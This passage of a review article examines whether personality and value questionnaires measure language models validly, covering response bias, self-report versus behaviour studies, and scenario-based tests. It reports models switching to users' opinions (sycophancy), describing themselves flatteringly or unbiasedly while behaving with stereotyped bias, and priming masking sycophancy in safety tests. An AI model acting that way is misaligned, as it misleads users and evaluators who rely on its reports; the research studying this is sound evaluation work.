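Meyer and colleagues also varied how they tested the open-weight models. They let models see earlier items, reversed the order of the answer options, and measured token probabilities instead of collecting replies. Across ten such conditions, the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95, and it was similar for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters.

Instruments with many reverse-keyed items may also differ from the others in other ways, such as subject matter. A comparison within one scale avoids that problem. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave the BFI to 25 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For extraversion, alpha was 0.93 on the forward-keyed items alone and 0.17 on the full scale. The full scales for the other four traits had higher alphas, from 0.63 to 0.80, so mixing forward-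 and reverse-keyed items does not always destroy the consistency of models' answers.

### Larger and proprietary models

Among the open-weight models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across traits and was never statistically significant.

Proprietary models did better. On agreeableness and conscientiousness their typical bias matched that of the median person, and on openness and extraversion it was about twice as large. When scores from forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items were compared on 14 instruments that contain both, the average size of the bias was 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.09 for the average person. The profiles of some models, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, still shifted substantially depending on which items were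 used.

The figure of 0.09 understates individual people's bias. It comes from averaging everyone's answers before calculating the bias, so people who tend to agree cancel out people who tend to disagree. The comparison with the median person avoids this, but random noise in one person's answers can look like bias. The best proprietary models may therefore already answer about as evenly as an ordinary person on some personality traits. Because the sample includes only ten proprietary models, Meyer and colleagues treat most of these results as descriptive.

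### The same problem in choices between gambles

Response bias can also affect tasks, which some researchers prefer to questionnaires because a task records a choice instead of a self-description. Suppose a task offers labelled options, and option B is the riskier gamble in one problem and option A in the next. A respondent who likes risk will choose B and then A, but a model that favours the letter B, or whichever option comes second, will choose B both times. If the riskier option were always B, this bias would look like a preference for risk.

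Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in the tasks as in the questionnaires. Consistency disappeared once the risky option changed places. Bias averaged 0.51 across the risk instruments and 0.30 across the personality scales. They suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests, including how people usually answer them, than about tests of risk-taking.

Only three of the 29 instruments were tasks, so the evidence on tasks is thinner than the evidence on questionnaires. One of the three, Decisions from Description, also has a design problem, because the position of the risky option changes with whether the gamble involves gains or losses. Many people avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose, and a model that had learned this pattern would appear to prefer a label. The result is a good reason to vary the position of the options in any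 such task, but it is weak evidence about longer tasks in which a model does not choose from a list.

### Could the models simply be alike?

The bias share describes differences between models, so a high share doesn't necessarily mean that each model's answers are mostly bias. If ten models all had an agreeableness of exactly 4.0 but differed slightly in how readily they agree with statements, all the variation between them would come from bias and the share would be 100%. A balanced questionnaire would still measure each model's agreeableness correctly.

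Some evidence suggests that models really are alike. Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between 244 models accounted for only 3% of the variance in Big Five scores. Kocielnik and colleagues found that Big Five scores ranked models consistently across test conditions, with coefficients from 0.83 to 0.96. These findings are compatible because small differences can still be stable. A stable ranking could also reflect stable biases, and Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly constant within a questionnaire.

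Similarity cannot be the whole explanation. For many models, the gap between forward-keyed and recoded reverse-keyed scores was large in absolute terms, but similarity alone would have made it small. The trait estimates also clustered near the midpoint for every trait, whereas models that shared the character of a helpful assistant should have clustered at high agreeableness and low neuroticism.

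Part of that clustering comes from the answer scale. The equation lets trait and bias vary independently, but an average answer cannot exceed 5. A model with a bias of 1.5 can therefore only receive a trait estimate between 2.5 and 3.5, and a model that gives the same answer to every item always receives 3. Strong bias thus hides any trait differences between models and raises the bias share further. The 81–90% figure is best read as a description of these scores in this group of models, not as an estimate of how much character language models have.

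Other kinds of test do find differences between models that a general lean cannot explain. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as emotional tone, concreteness and morality. They separated the ratings into what the models agreed on, each model's general lean, each model's distinctive ratings of particular words, and noise. These distinctive ratings made up 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. A model's unusual ratings on one quality also helped to predict its unusual ratings on others. It is not yet known whether such differences affect what models do for users.

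### One respondent at temperature zero

Meyer and colleagues chose temperature 0 so that random sampling would not affect the answers, but this setting can exaggerate a bias. Suppose a model gives "4" a probability of 40% on a forward-keyed item and 35% on a reverse-keyed one, and "4" is the most likely answer both times. At temperature 0 it answers "4" to both, and the answers don't show any difference in the remaining probabilities. Some of the models that never changed their answer may have had only weak preferences for it.

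The token-probability condition partly addresses this concern, because it keeps the information that temperature 0 discards, and the link between keying and consistency held there too. Contreras also found the problem with extraversion at temperature 1.0, averaging 30 replies per item. The decision to count each model as one respondent is harder to test. Meyer and colleagues defend it by arguing that a deployed model's default behaviour matters most for its use. Their results do not conflict with the high reliabilities that Serapio-García and colleagues found, because those came from varying the biography and prompt wording within a single model.

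### Items that do not suit a machine

The equation counts as bias anything that moves answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in the same direction, even a reasonable reaction to what the items say. For example, a model that rejects any statement implying that it has feelings will disagree with "I worry about things" and may also disagree with a reverse-keyed item such as "I feel comfortable with myself". The equation would count this as a bias towards disagreement.

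Plisiecki and colleagues found evidence that such reactions matter. They had models answer questionnaires first with no stated identity and then as a typical human, and picked out the items on which the models disagreed less when answering as a human. Scores on these items correlated at 0.86 with the single dimension common to all 45 questionnaires. Many of the items were about experiences such as mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. Some of what Meyer and colleagues call response bias may therefore be a difference in how willing models are to describe themselves as if they were people.

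Items written for machines may reduce the problem. Contreras wrote 240 statements about things a chatbot can do, such as giving more background than the user asked for, about half of them reverse-keyed. On the 100 items kept for the final scales, the gap between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed scores was at most 0.22 points. But two of the five scales had few reverse-keyed items left, so the check was weak for those.

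### What balanced keying can repair

Balanced keying removes a constant bias from the average score, and comparing the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed halves of the scale shows which models have that bias. If the scale is long enough, balanced keying can also recover small trait differences. In the earlier example, the trait accounted for only 9% of the variance in each answer. Averaging 60 balanced items would remove the bias and most of the noise, leaving the trait to account for about 93% of the remaining variance. A low average correlation between items is therefore not enough reason to discard a long balanced scale.

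Meyer and colleagues suggest that if a scale has too few reverse-keyed items, the answer options could be reversed on half of its items, so that 5 sometimes means "strongly disagree". This would take much less work than writing new items, but nobody has tested it on these instruments. Reversing the options on every item did not help. Measuring a model's bias on one questionnaire and subtracting it from another score is also unsafe, because the bias was less stable between questionnaires and tasks than within a single questionnaire.

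Balancing a scale with reverse-keyed items does not remove social desirability bias, because a model biased toward flattering answers will agree with "I am kind" and disagree with "I am rude", just as a kind respondent would. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Their results suggested that the training shifts Big Five scores in this flattering direction, and the equation counts that shift as part of the trait.

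Balancing also cannot show that a model behaves as it describes itself. The scales Contreras wrote for machines had alphas above 0.9, but the models' scores on them had little relation to human ratings of the same models' replies to ordinary requests.

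## Whether questionnaire answers predict what a model does

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether language models act in line with their questionnaire answers, and found that they mostly do not. The team gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. The models ranged from the small Qwen2.5 1.5B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model also did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

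- For risk-taking, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over in a game called the Columbia Card Task. Good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.
- For sycophancy, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposite opinion. The score is how often the model switched to the user's side.
- For honesty, the model answered factual questions, stated its confidence, and later rated its confidence in the same answers again.
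- For implicit bias, the model matched words with good or bad meanings to two social groups, such as Black and white people.

The researchers ran everything three times for each combination of three system prompts (general instructions placed before the conversation) and three temperatures, which gave 27 results per model. They then checked whether each trait correlated with each behaviour, and whether the direction matched research on people. For example, people with more self-control usually take fewer risks.

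About 24% of the links between questionnaire answers and behaviour were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so answers and behaviour were somewhat related. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the same direction as in humans, and chance would produce 50%. Across all links, significant or not, Qwen3 235B matched the human direction 82% of the time and was the only model clearly above chance.

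The questionnaire failed to predict behavior even though the instruction-tuned models answered it coherently. Their answers were steadier than those of base models, and their traits correlated much as they do in people. Han and colleagues could easily tell from a model's questionnaire answers whether it had been told to be agreeable (a coefficient of 3.95), but they could not tell from its sycophancy (0.03).

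These results may mean that a model's answers about itself reveal little about its behaviour, or only that the Big Five traits are too broad to predict it. Even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates above about 0.20 with a specific behaviour.

### Asking about one specific behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues, a team that includes the earlier study's authors, tried to separate these explanations. They gave 11 models similar tasks and compared the BFI with items based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory in which people act on their intentions. Those intentions depend on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. The items therefore name a particular action and setting. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

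| Type of scale | Example item | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five | "I see myself as someone who is talkative." | 1 to 5 |
| Planned behaviour | "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" (the item then names the card game and its 20 rounds) | 1 to 7 |

Each task had two strategies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. A model rated 13 statements about one strategy and then did the task. In another run, it rated the same statements about the other strategy. The 27 settings and two strategies gave 54 pairs of answers and behaviour per model and task. The behaviour score measured how well the model's choices fitted the strategy it had just rated.

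At first, the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, so the model could still see its answers while it acted. The average correlation between answers and behavior was 0.25 across the four tasks and 0.40 without the implicit bias task, which is within the human range. The Big Five did not predict behavior. Its highest average correlation on the other three tasks was 0.07, and 3 of 88 combinations of model, task and trait were significant, when about four would be expected by chance.

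The team then ran the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, which is closer to how a developer would use a questionnaire to predict behaviour after release.

| Task | Scale | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

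Only 2 of the 11 models stayed coherent overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen3 235B, the most coherent model in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

### Priming or a stable tendency

A model's questionnaire answers can match its behaviour for two reasons. The questionnaire itself may influence what the model does next, which is called *priming*, or a stable tendency, perhaps from training, may shape both the answers and the behaviour. Only a stable tendency would still produce a match when the questionnaire and the behaviour are tested in separate conversations.

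Priming can strongly affect sycophancy. With no questionnaire in the conversation, the models switched to the user's opinion in 55% of dilemmas. They switched in 43% after rating statements about deferring to the user, and in about 0% after rating statements about independent judgement. A safety tester who asked about independence and then tested for sycophancy in the same conversation would conclude that the models were hardly sycophantic.

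A questionnaire can affect behavior on a task without mentioning that task. After the BFI, the models switched in only 17% of dilemmas, and they turned over an average of 13.2 cards in the card game, compared with 8.9 without a questionnaire. Implicit bias hardly changed regardless of what the models were given first, so Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the bias to training.

The researchers also assigned the models 30 characters, including a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians, to give them a more stable identity. The characters made the answers more repeatable, raising the correlation between intention scores from matching conversations from 0.53 to 0.67. But in separate conversations, the link between sycophancy and intention only moved from −0.07 to 0.09, and for honesty the link with attitude weakened from 0.53 to 0.38. No model that had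 been incoherent became coherent. A character description gives a model material for describing itself, but it probably has little bearing on decisions such as how many cards to turn over.

### What these correlations measure

Kocielnik and colleagues count a negative correlation on the implicit-bias task as support for the theory, noting that people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But in people, the correlation between stated and implicit attitudes is usually weakly positive. The team also included the task as a control, where specific items were not supposed to predict behaviour. A prediction this loose is hard to refute. They count 41 of 77 results as both significant and in line with theory, and eight of those 41 are negative correlations on this task.

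The scoring could produce such a correlation without any suppression. Suppose a model rates its intention to sort words without bias at 6 and its intention to sort them quickly and intuitively at 3, then sorts the words in the same stereotyped way every time.

| Strategy in the questionnaire | Intention | How well the sorting fits that strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 6 | 0.2 |
| Quick and intuitive | 3 | 0.8 |

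The 54 pairs would all lie near these two points, so the correlation would be close to −1, even though the model's behaviour never changed. It is useful to know that this invented model endorses fairness but sorts by stereotype, but its correlation doesn't show that a stronger intention to be fair goes with more bias. When the team compared matched runs using the raw bias scores, the correlation was only 0.16, with the opposite sign.

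The results for honesty and sycophancy also fall into two clusters, one for each strategy. Comparing matched runs for sycophancy gave a correlation of −0.02. This check doesn't work for honesty because the two strategies, matching confidence to accuracy and keeping confidence steady, are not opposites. The average honesty correlation in separate conversations was 0.53, but it depends heavily on three models with correlations between 0.86 and 0.97. Seven others had 0.15 or less, so the average does not describe a typical model.

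Risk-taking is the only task where answers and behaviour also rose and fell together within each strategy. Comparing matched runs raised the correlation for this task from 0.22 to 0.46. So the most convincing evidence that specific items predict behaviour comes from the task with the weakest of the three positive correlations, and only when the model could see its answers.

Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the Big Five is also uneven. The specific items covered two opposite strategies, so the answers could be expected to vary. The BFI was the same every time, and its scores varied only with the system prompt, the temperature and the random seed. When the team repeated the BFI under identical settings, openness scores from the two conversations correlated at 0.01. Variation of that kind is noise, so it could not have predicted behaviour in another conversation.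 The same problem may have affected the 2025 study, which varied nearly the same settings.

Assigning characters made the test of the Big Five fairer because it raised the repeat correlation for openness to 0.61. Big Five scores still did not predict behavior in separate conversations, where the correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.07.

### Do worse scores mean worse behaviour?

So far the comparisons have been between different runs of one model. Someone choosing between models needs to know whether the model with the worse score also behaves worse. Among the 11 models, those with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks, as theory predicts, but those with higher openness scores showed more implicit bias, contrary to the theory. Eleven models are too few to establish whether scores predict differences in behavior between models.

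In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested more models on behaviour closer to ordinary use. They gave 17 models three established questionnaires, with five runs each, and paired each questionnaire with a realistic task.

| Questionnaire | Task | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men of the same ages and occupations | Difference in gender-stereotyped words |
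| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities to Black and white users | Difference in the neighbourhoods' income, employment and similar indicators |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Give advice on 227 dilemmas | How often the advice favours a value such as care or respect for authority |

Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another in the directions theory predicts. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). Models with higher scores for valuing authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women need men's protection (0.43), and those with higher scores for valuing fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37).

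None of the questionnaires predicted behaviour. The correlations between scores and behaviour were weakly positive or negative for morality. They were negative for sexism and racism, so the models with the most biased behaviour tended to have the least biased scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and kindness. Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but recommend worse neighbourhoods to Black users.

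Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt question about women or Black people may trigger safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. Unreliable answers may also have contributed. When the team reversed the order of the answer options, only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on the sexism questionnaire stayed the same.

The behaviour scores have weaknesses too. The published list of "communal" words, which are supposed to be stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so a letter about a woman will tend to count as more communal just because it uses possessive pronouns. This would affect every model, so it may not change their ranking much, but it makes the sexism score harder to interpret. The team also used only one task for each questionnaire, and a model could be fair in its letters but unfair in other tasks.

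### Does averaging over many situations help?

A defender of broad traits could reply that no single task is a fair test. Psychologists use traits to describe what people do across many situations, and any one act depends on much else. If a trait correlates at $r$ with each of $k$ acts, and the acts have nothing else in common, its correlation with their average is

$$r_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)r^2}}$$

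With $r = 0.20$ and 20 different acts, this gives 0.67. A scale that only weakly predicts a single act could therefore predict general conduct well.

Contreras came close to testing this with the questionnaire written for machines. Each of 25 models replied five times to 20 varied requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies on the five traits the questionnaire measures. The average correlation across traits between the models' questionnaire scores and the human ratings was 0.09. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, which covers habits such as adding disclaimers and unrequested offers of help. But with only 25 models, even that correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70.

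The result for caution is more informative because human raters agreed better about how cautious the models were than about any other trait, so there was a real difference to predict. The models' own caution scores correlated with the ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. The questionnaire still failed to predict the ratings when scores were averaged over many requests or when the items were written for machines.

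### Fitting the behaviour to the trait

Researchers can look for behaviour that reflects a broad trait instead of making the questionnaire more specific. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses short scenarios for narrower parts of the Big Five, such as sociability and trust. A respondent chooses a number from 0 to 99, for instance how many points to allocate, and explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 then rates the response for the trait on a scale from 1 to 5.

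The team tested the scenarios on Chinese-speaking participants and kept the 11 whose ratings correlated with the participants' own questionnaire answers. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.54, in samples of 47 or 94 people. Because the team rewrote and retested scenarios that failed, some of the 11 may have passed partly by luck.

They then gave the questionnaire and the scenarios to 14 models. With $K_i$ for the questionnaire score on trait $i$ and $D_i$ for the behaviour score, the gap between them is

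$$G = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(K_i - D_i)^2$$

averaged over three runs. A model whose two scores differed by one point on every trait would have a gap of 1.

| Respondent | Gap |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.189 |
| GPT-4o | 0.283 |
| People | 0.445 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.834 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.170 |

Eleven of the 14 models had a larger gap between their self-ratings and their behaviour scores than people did. A small gap is not necessarily a good sign. Qwen3 1.7B's gap was small because it rated itself about 3 out of 5 on every trait and its behaviour scores were also near the middle.

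Large gaps often came from flattering self-descriptions. GLM-5 rated its own neuroticism at 1.08, but its behaviour scored 3.39. Part of this difference may come from the method, because Yang and colleagues adjusted the behaviour scores to match the spread of human answers but left the questionnaire scores unadjusted. A model that gave itself extreme ratings was therefore likely to show a large gap.

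Assigning characters again changed models' answers more than their behaviour. When the team told 14 models to be high or low on a trait, the behaviour of 12 ended up further from the target than their answers did. Having a model first state its personality, identify which traits the situation involved, and plan a consistent action reduced the average gap by 21% across 13 models. But these instructions change the test setup, so the improvement does not make an ordinary questionnaire any better at predicting ordinary behaviour.

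### What a specific scale gives up

Making a scale specific enough to predict behaviour removes much of the reason for using a scale. The Big Five is attractive because one set of questions is supposed to help predict behaviour in many situations. A model's intention to avoid losses in a card game doesn't predict how it will give medical advice, and may not even predict its investment decisions. A developer would need a new questionnaire for each behaviour and would have to know beforehand which behaviours to worry about, whereas a general scale might have helped to find unexpected problems.

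Researchers can compare a model's extraversion score with those of thousands of people, but flexible evaluation has no such reference group for loyalty to a strategy in the Columbia Card Task. Its items must also be checked again for each task. In the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, the average alpha for the attitude scale ranged from 0.18 to 0.78 depending on the task.

A specific questionnaire item also closely resembles the behaviour it predicts. If a model says it will play cautiously and then does, the match shows that it followed its stated plan, but little about why it did so or what else it might do. Naming the behaviour can also prime the model to do it. Putting the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations prevents this, but most of the predictive power disappeared under that setup.

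The questionnaire may save very little work. The specific scale for risk-taking has 13 items for each strategy and the card game has 20 rounds, so a tester might as well run the game. A specific questionnaire would be more useful for behaviour that is slow, expensive or dangerous to stage, such as a long project in which a model has access to real tools. None of these studies tested whether a questionnaire can predict that kind of behaviour.

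## Questionnaire items rewritten as realistic situations

If a model's ratings of itself reveal little about its behaviour, researchers can measure the same trait by replacing the questionnaire's statements with situations from ordinary use. This is called a situational judgement test. Employers have long used such tests to select staff, for instance by describing an angry customer and asking what the applicant would do. For a chatbot, a natural situation is a user who wants advice. Researchers give every model the same prewritten situations, so the items are as fixed as those of a questionnaire.

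### Eight thousand questions from 71 items

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early example, TRAIT, a test based on the 44 items of the BFI and 27 items about narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. GPT-4 expanded these 71 items into 1,600 more specific descriptions, then drew on a large database of everyday events to write five situations for each. This gave 8,000 multiple-choice questions.

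One situation began as the questionnaire item "I'm outgoing and sociable". GPT-4 narrowed this to a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones, then described someone who walks to clear their mind and finds it less peaceful when friends come along. Two of the four answers are sociable, such as inviting a friend to a mindfulness class, and the other two are solitary.

When eight models could reply in their own words, they refused to answer 54% of the BFI items but only 3% of the Big Five questions in TRAIT's new format. Reversing the order of the options changed 62% of the answers on the BFI and 34% on TRAIT. Rewording the questions changed about a quarter of the answers on both tests.

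Answers also depended heavily on the situation. Given five situations based on the same description, models often chose the high-trait answer in two or three and rarely in none or all five. Lee and colleagues consider this natural, because people also act differently in different situations. But a model answering at random would choose two or three high-trait answers in 62.5% of such sets, so this pattern alone is not evidence of sensible judgement. Some traits did show a clear tendency. For example, GPT-4 chose the conscientious answer 93% of the time.

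Two psychologists checked 200 questions and correctly identified whether an answer showed a high or low level of the trait in 97.5% of cases. This is good evidence that the answers match the traits, but it also means the trait level each answer represents is easy to guess. GPT-4 scored 0 for psychopathy, which might only mean that it could identify and avoid the answers that indicate psychopathy.

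### Using people to find out what a reply indicates

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses 104 real queries, 26 from each of four sources: two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the newspaper advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each query, 520 in total, and the study did not rely on how those replies looked.

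The team then recruited 681 people, who filled in short questionnaires about the Big Five and about ten basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The values include power, security, conformity and benevolence, which is concern for the people close to you. Participants also rated how similar replies were to their own thoughts on a scale from 1 to 6, and about 46 people rated each reply. The team treated agreement with a reply as a sign of a value if the reply's ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with how strongly people held that value.

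For example, a student asks whether to stay friends with someone who has started taking drugs, and one reply recommends involving a trusted adult. Ratings of this reply correlated at 0.53 with valuing conformity and at −0.36 with valuing self-direction.

This effort was justified because when the team first told GPT-4o to write replies that expressed particular values, only 11.25% matched the intended value. The team also tested 20 items from each of two older datasets that labelled texts by the values they seemed to express. Human ratings supported the original label for one of the 20 items from the first dataset and two of the 20 from the second.

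However, some of the links in Value Portrait are strange. One reply advises a lonely user to contact family and old friends. Its ratings correlated at 0.49 with valuing achievement and −0.34 with valuing benevolence. These links may be real, or they may be due to chance. With 46 raters, a reply unrelated to a value will still reach a correlation of 0.30 with it about 2% of the time. The 520 replies and ten values make 5,200 combinations, so about 110 would reach 0.30 by chance even if no reply were related to any value. The dataset has 286 positive links to values, so a substantial minority may be accidental.

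### Scoring replies by their probability

In the original version of the test, models rated how much each reply resembled their own thoughts, as people had done. Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 across the ten values. But these ratings are still self-report, and all the items kept for a value are forward-keyed, so a general tendency to give high ratings could have raised alpha, as it did on the one-sided questionnaires that Meyer and colleagues studied.

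Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used the same replies but measured how likely a model was to write them. For a reply $r$ made up of tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$, following a query $s$, the log-probability is

$$\log P(r \mid s) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid s, x_{<t})$$

A model's score for a value is the average log-probability of the replies linked to that value. The researchers average within each query first and then across queries, so a query with several relevant replies does not count for more. They then rank the ten values for each model and compare this ranking with the one from its questionnaire answers. They do the same for the Big Five.

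This sum penalises long replies. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, a 40-token reply scores −27.7 and a 60-token reply scores −41.6, regardless of what they recommend. The team therefore repeated the analysis with the average log-probability per token. The table shows average rank correlations for eight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families.

| Profiles compared | Whole reply | Average per token |
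|---|---|---|
| Two questionnaires about values | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Two Big Five questionnaires | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Replies and questionnaires about values | 0.28 to 0.31 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Replies and Big Five questionnaires | 0.11 to 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.17 |

Under both scoring methods, questionnaire scores matched each other far more closely than they matched the replies. But close agreement between the questionnaires is to be expected, because in each pair one is a shortened form of the other. Across individual models, the correlation between replies and the longer Big Five questionnaire ranged from −0.50 to 0.90, which is unsurprising because each correlation compares rankings of only five traits.

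Reply length may explain the modest agreement on values. In seven of the eight models, replies linked to benevolence had the highest average probability, and benevolence also tends to score high on questionnaires. The models might favour benevolent replies, or those replies might just be shorter. The agreement disappeared once the team adjusted for length.

The replies were also less consistent than the questionnaire answers. On the BFI, the trait an item measured explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with about 9% expected by chance. It explained no more of the variation in reply probabilities than would be expected by chance. A model that described itself as agreeable across items did not consistently favour the agreeable replies.

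### Items that give away their purpose

Song and colleagues suggest that models answer questionnaires consistently because the wording makes it obvious what each item measures. For example, the word "forgiving" in a BFI item is clearly about agreeableness. A model trained to be helpful and harmless can recognise the desirable answer and give it every time, even if it has no general tendency to behave that way.

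To test this, the team showed seven of the models an item and the definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 for perfect recognition and falls with missed and false matches. Average F1 was between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires but only 0.09 on the Value Portrait replies.

The figure for Value Portrait may be low because the realistic replies hide their purpose well, or because some of the links between replies and values arose by chance, and no model could recognise those. Few people would guess, for example, that advice to phone an old friend indicates a love of achievement.

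A second experiment avoids this problem by changing only the questionnaires. The team rewrote all 84 items of the longer values questionnaire and the BFI to make their purpose less obvious. For instance, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

| | Values, original | Values, disguised | Big Five, original | Big Five, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
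| Recognition (F1) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Variation explained by the value or trait | 53% | 43% | 49% | 24% |
| Correlation with the reply profile | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

Consistency on the BFI fell in all eight models. On the values questionnaire it fell in five, and the average drop could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Agreement with the replies rose on both questionnaires, as expected if the original wording had encouraged models to describe themselves favorably.

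Besides changing how obvious the items were, the rewriting made them narrower and often about domestic tasks, such as checking the locks before bed or repairing a leaking pipe. A chatbot has no locks or pipes, so its answers might become less consistent because the items suit it less well. People might also answer the narrower items less consistently, but the study did not run a matching test on people.

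A comparison of four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models gives some further support to the explanation. Instruction tuning raised the share of variation explained by the value from 42% to 61% on the original items, but the share stayed at about 45% on the disguised items. This suggests that instruction tuning strengthens the response to an obvious value, though four pairs are very few and the BFI showed no consistent effect.

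Personas produced a similar contrast. The team told models to answer as, for example, a person over 80 or someone with left-wing views, and compared the changes with real differences in the European Social Survey. Answers to the longer values questionnaire shifted in the same direction as the human data in 62 of 80 cases. Reply probabilities did so in 40 of 80, the number expected by chance. The models could evidently reproduce how such people describe their values, but this ability did not affect which replies they were likely to write.

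### Do the replies and questionnaires match in people?

A weak match between questionnaires and replies in models would mean little if the two were also unrelated in people, so Song and colleagues checked this with the Value Portrait participants. They worked out the links between replies and values from four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested every fifth. People rated replies higher when the replies matched their own questionnaire profiles, and this result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

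But the effect was tiny. After the team controlled for differences between replies and between participants, the correlation was 0.06 for values and 0.03 for the Big Five. These figures describe single ratings, which are noisy, so averages over many replies would show a stronger correlation. Even so, correlations this small give little reason to expect a model's replies to closely match its questionnaire answers.

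Average human ratings provide a better comparison. The values linked to the replies explained 8.4% of the variation in these averages, against 2.3% expected by chance. They explained 2.2% of the variation in the models' reply probabilities. The Big Five showed no significant pattern even in people. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that people and models differ on values, but much weaker evidence that they differ on personality.

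### Set replies and open models

An outside researcher can use this scoring method only if the developer gives access to token probabilities. That is why all eight models were open-weight. A company could apply the method to its own closed models, but others could not easily check the result.

The method also measures the probability of replies that GPT-4o wrote, and a model may be unlikely to write any of them. To check, the team had each model write ten replies of its own per query and ranked these and the five GPT-4o replies by probability. Across all models, the most probable GPT-4o reply had a median rank of 4. For both Gemma models the median was 11, so all ten of the model's own replies typically ranked above every GPT-4o reply. The relative probabilities that the Gemma models assign to the GPT-4o replies may therefore have little bearing on what their users would see.

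The probability a model assigns to a reply depends on the reply's style and vocabulary as well as its advice. A model might prefer a cautious reply because the advice is cautious or because the sentence uses common words. Comparing several wordings of the same advice would help separate these explanations, but Value Portrait was not built for this. Free replies avoid the problem, but a person or program must interpret them.

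### From a questionnaire statement to a user's dilemma

Google Research's STAR framework uses free replies. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) started with 260 statements from established questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsivity. They kept the 155 that could be turned into advice of the form "I recommend that a person should…". They dropped statements about reflexes such as sweating when anxious, abilities such as detecting lies, and things that happen to a person, such as being taken advantage of.

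In one example the team gave its raters, the statement is a recommendation to be future oriented. In the scenario, a user has enough savings either to pay more into a pension for a few years or to travel for a year while young and healthy. Choosing the pension supports the statement, and choosing to travel opposes it. The user does not mention the statement or any test.

Gemini 3 wrote the scenarios, and three people checked each one. The researchers removed a scenario if any rater objected that it wasn't a real dilemma, or that the two actions didn't reflect opposite answers to the statement. They removed 8% of the scenarios this way. To check whether the raters were paying attention, the researchers also gave them 100 scenarios paired with the wrong statements, and the raters rejected 87%.

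This left 2,262 scenarios, or about 15 per statement. For each scenario, ten people from a pool of 550, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, then chose the better action. The abstract of the current version gives 23,000 scenarios, but that is roughly the number of human choices (2,262 × 10 = 22,620).

The team collected 20 replies per scenario from each of 25 models. Models had to recommend one of the two actions in no more than two sentences. Without this instruction, most wrote long replies that said both options were possible. A judge model then matched each reply to one action or to neither. The raters had already settled what each action indicated, so the judge did not have to decide how empathetic or impulsive a reply was. The judge could not identify a choice in 4% of replies.

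### Where models and people disagree

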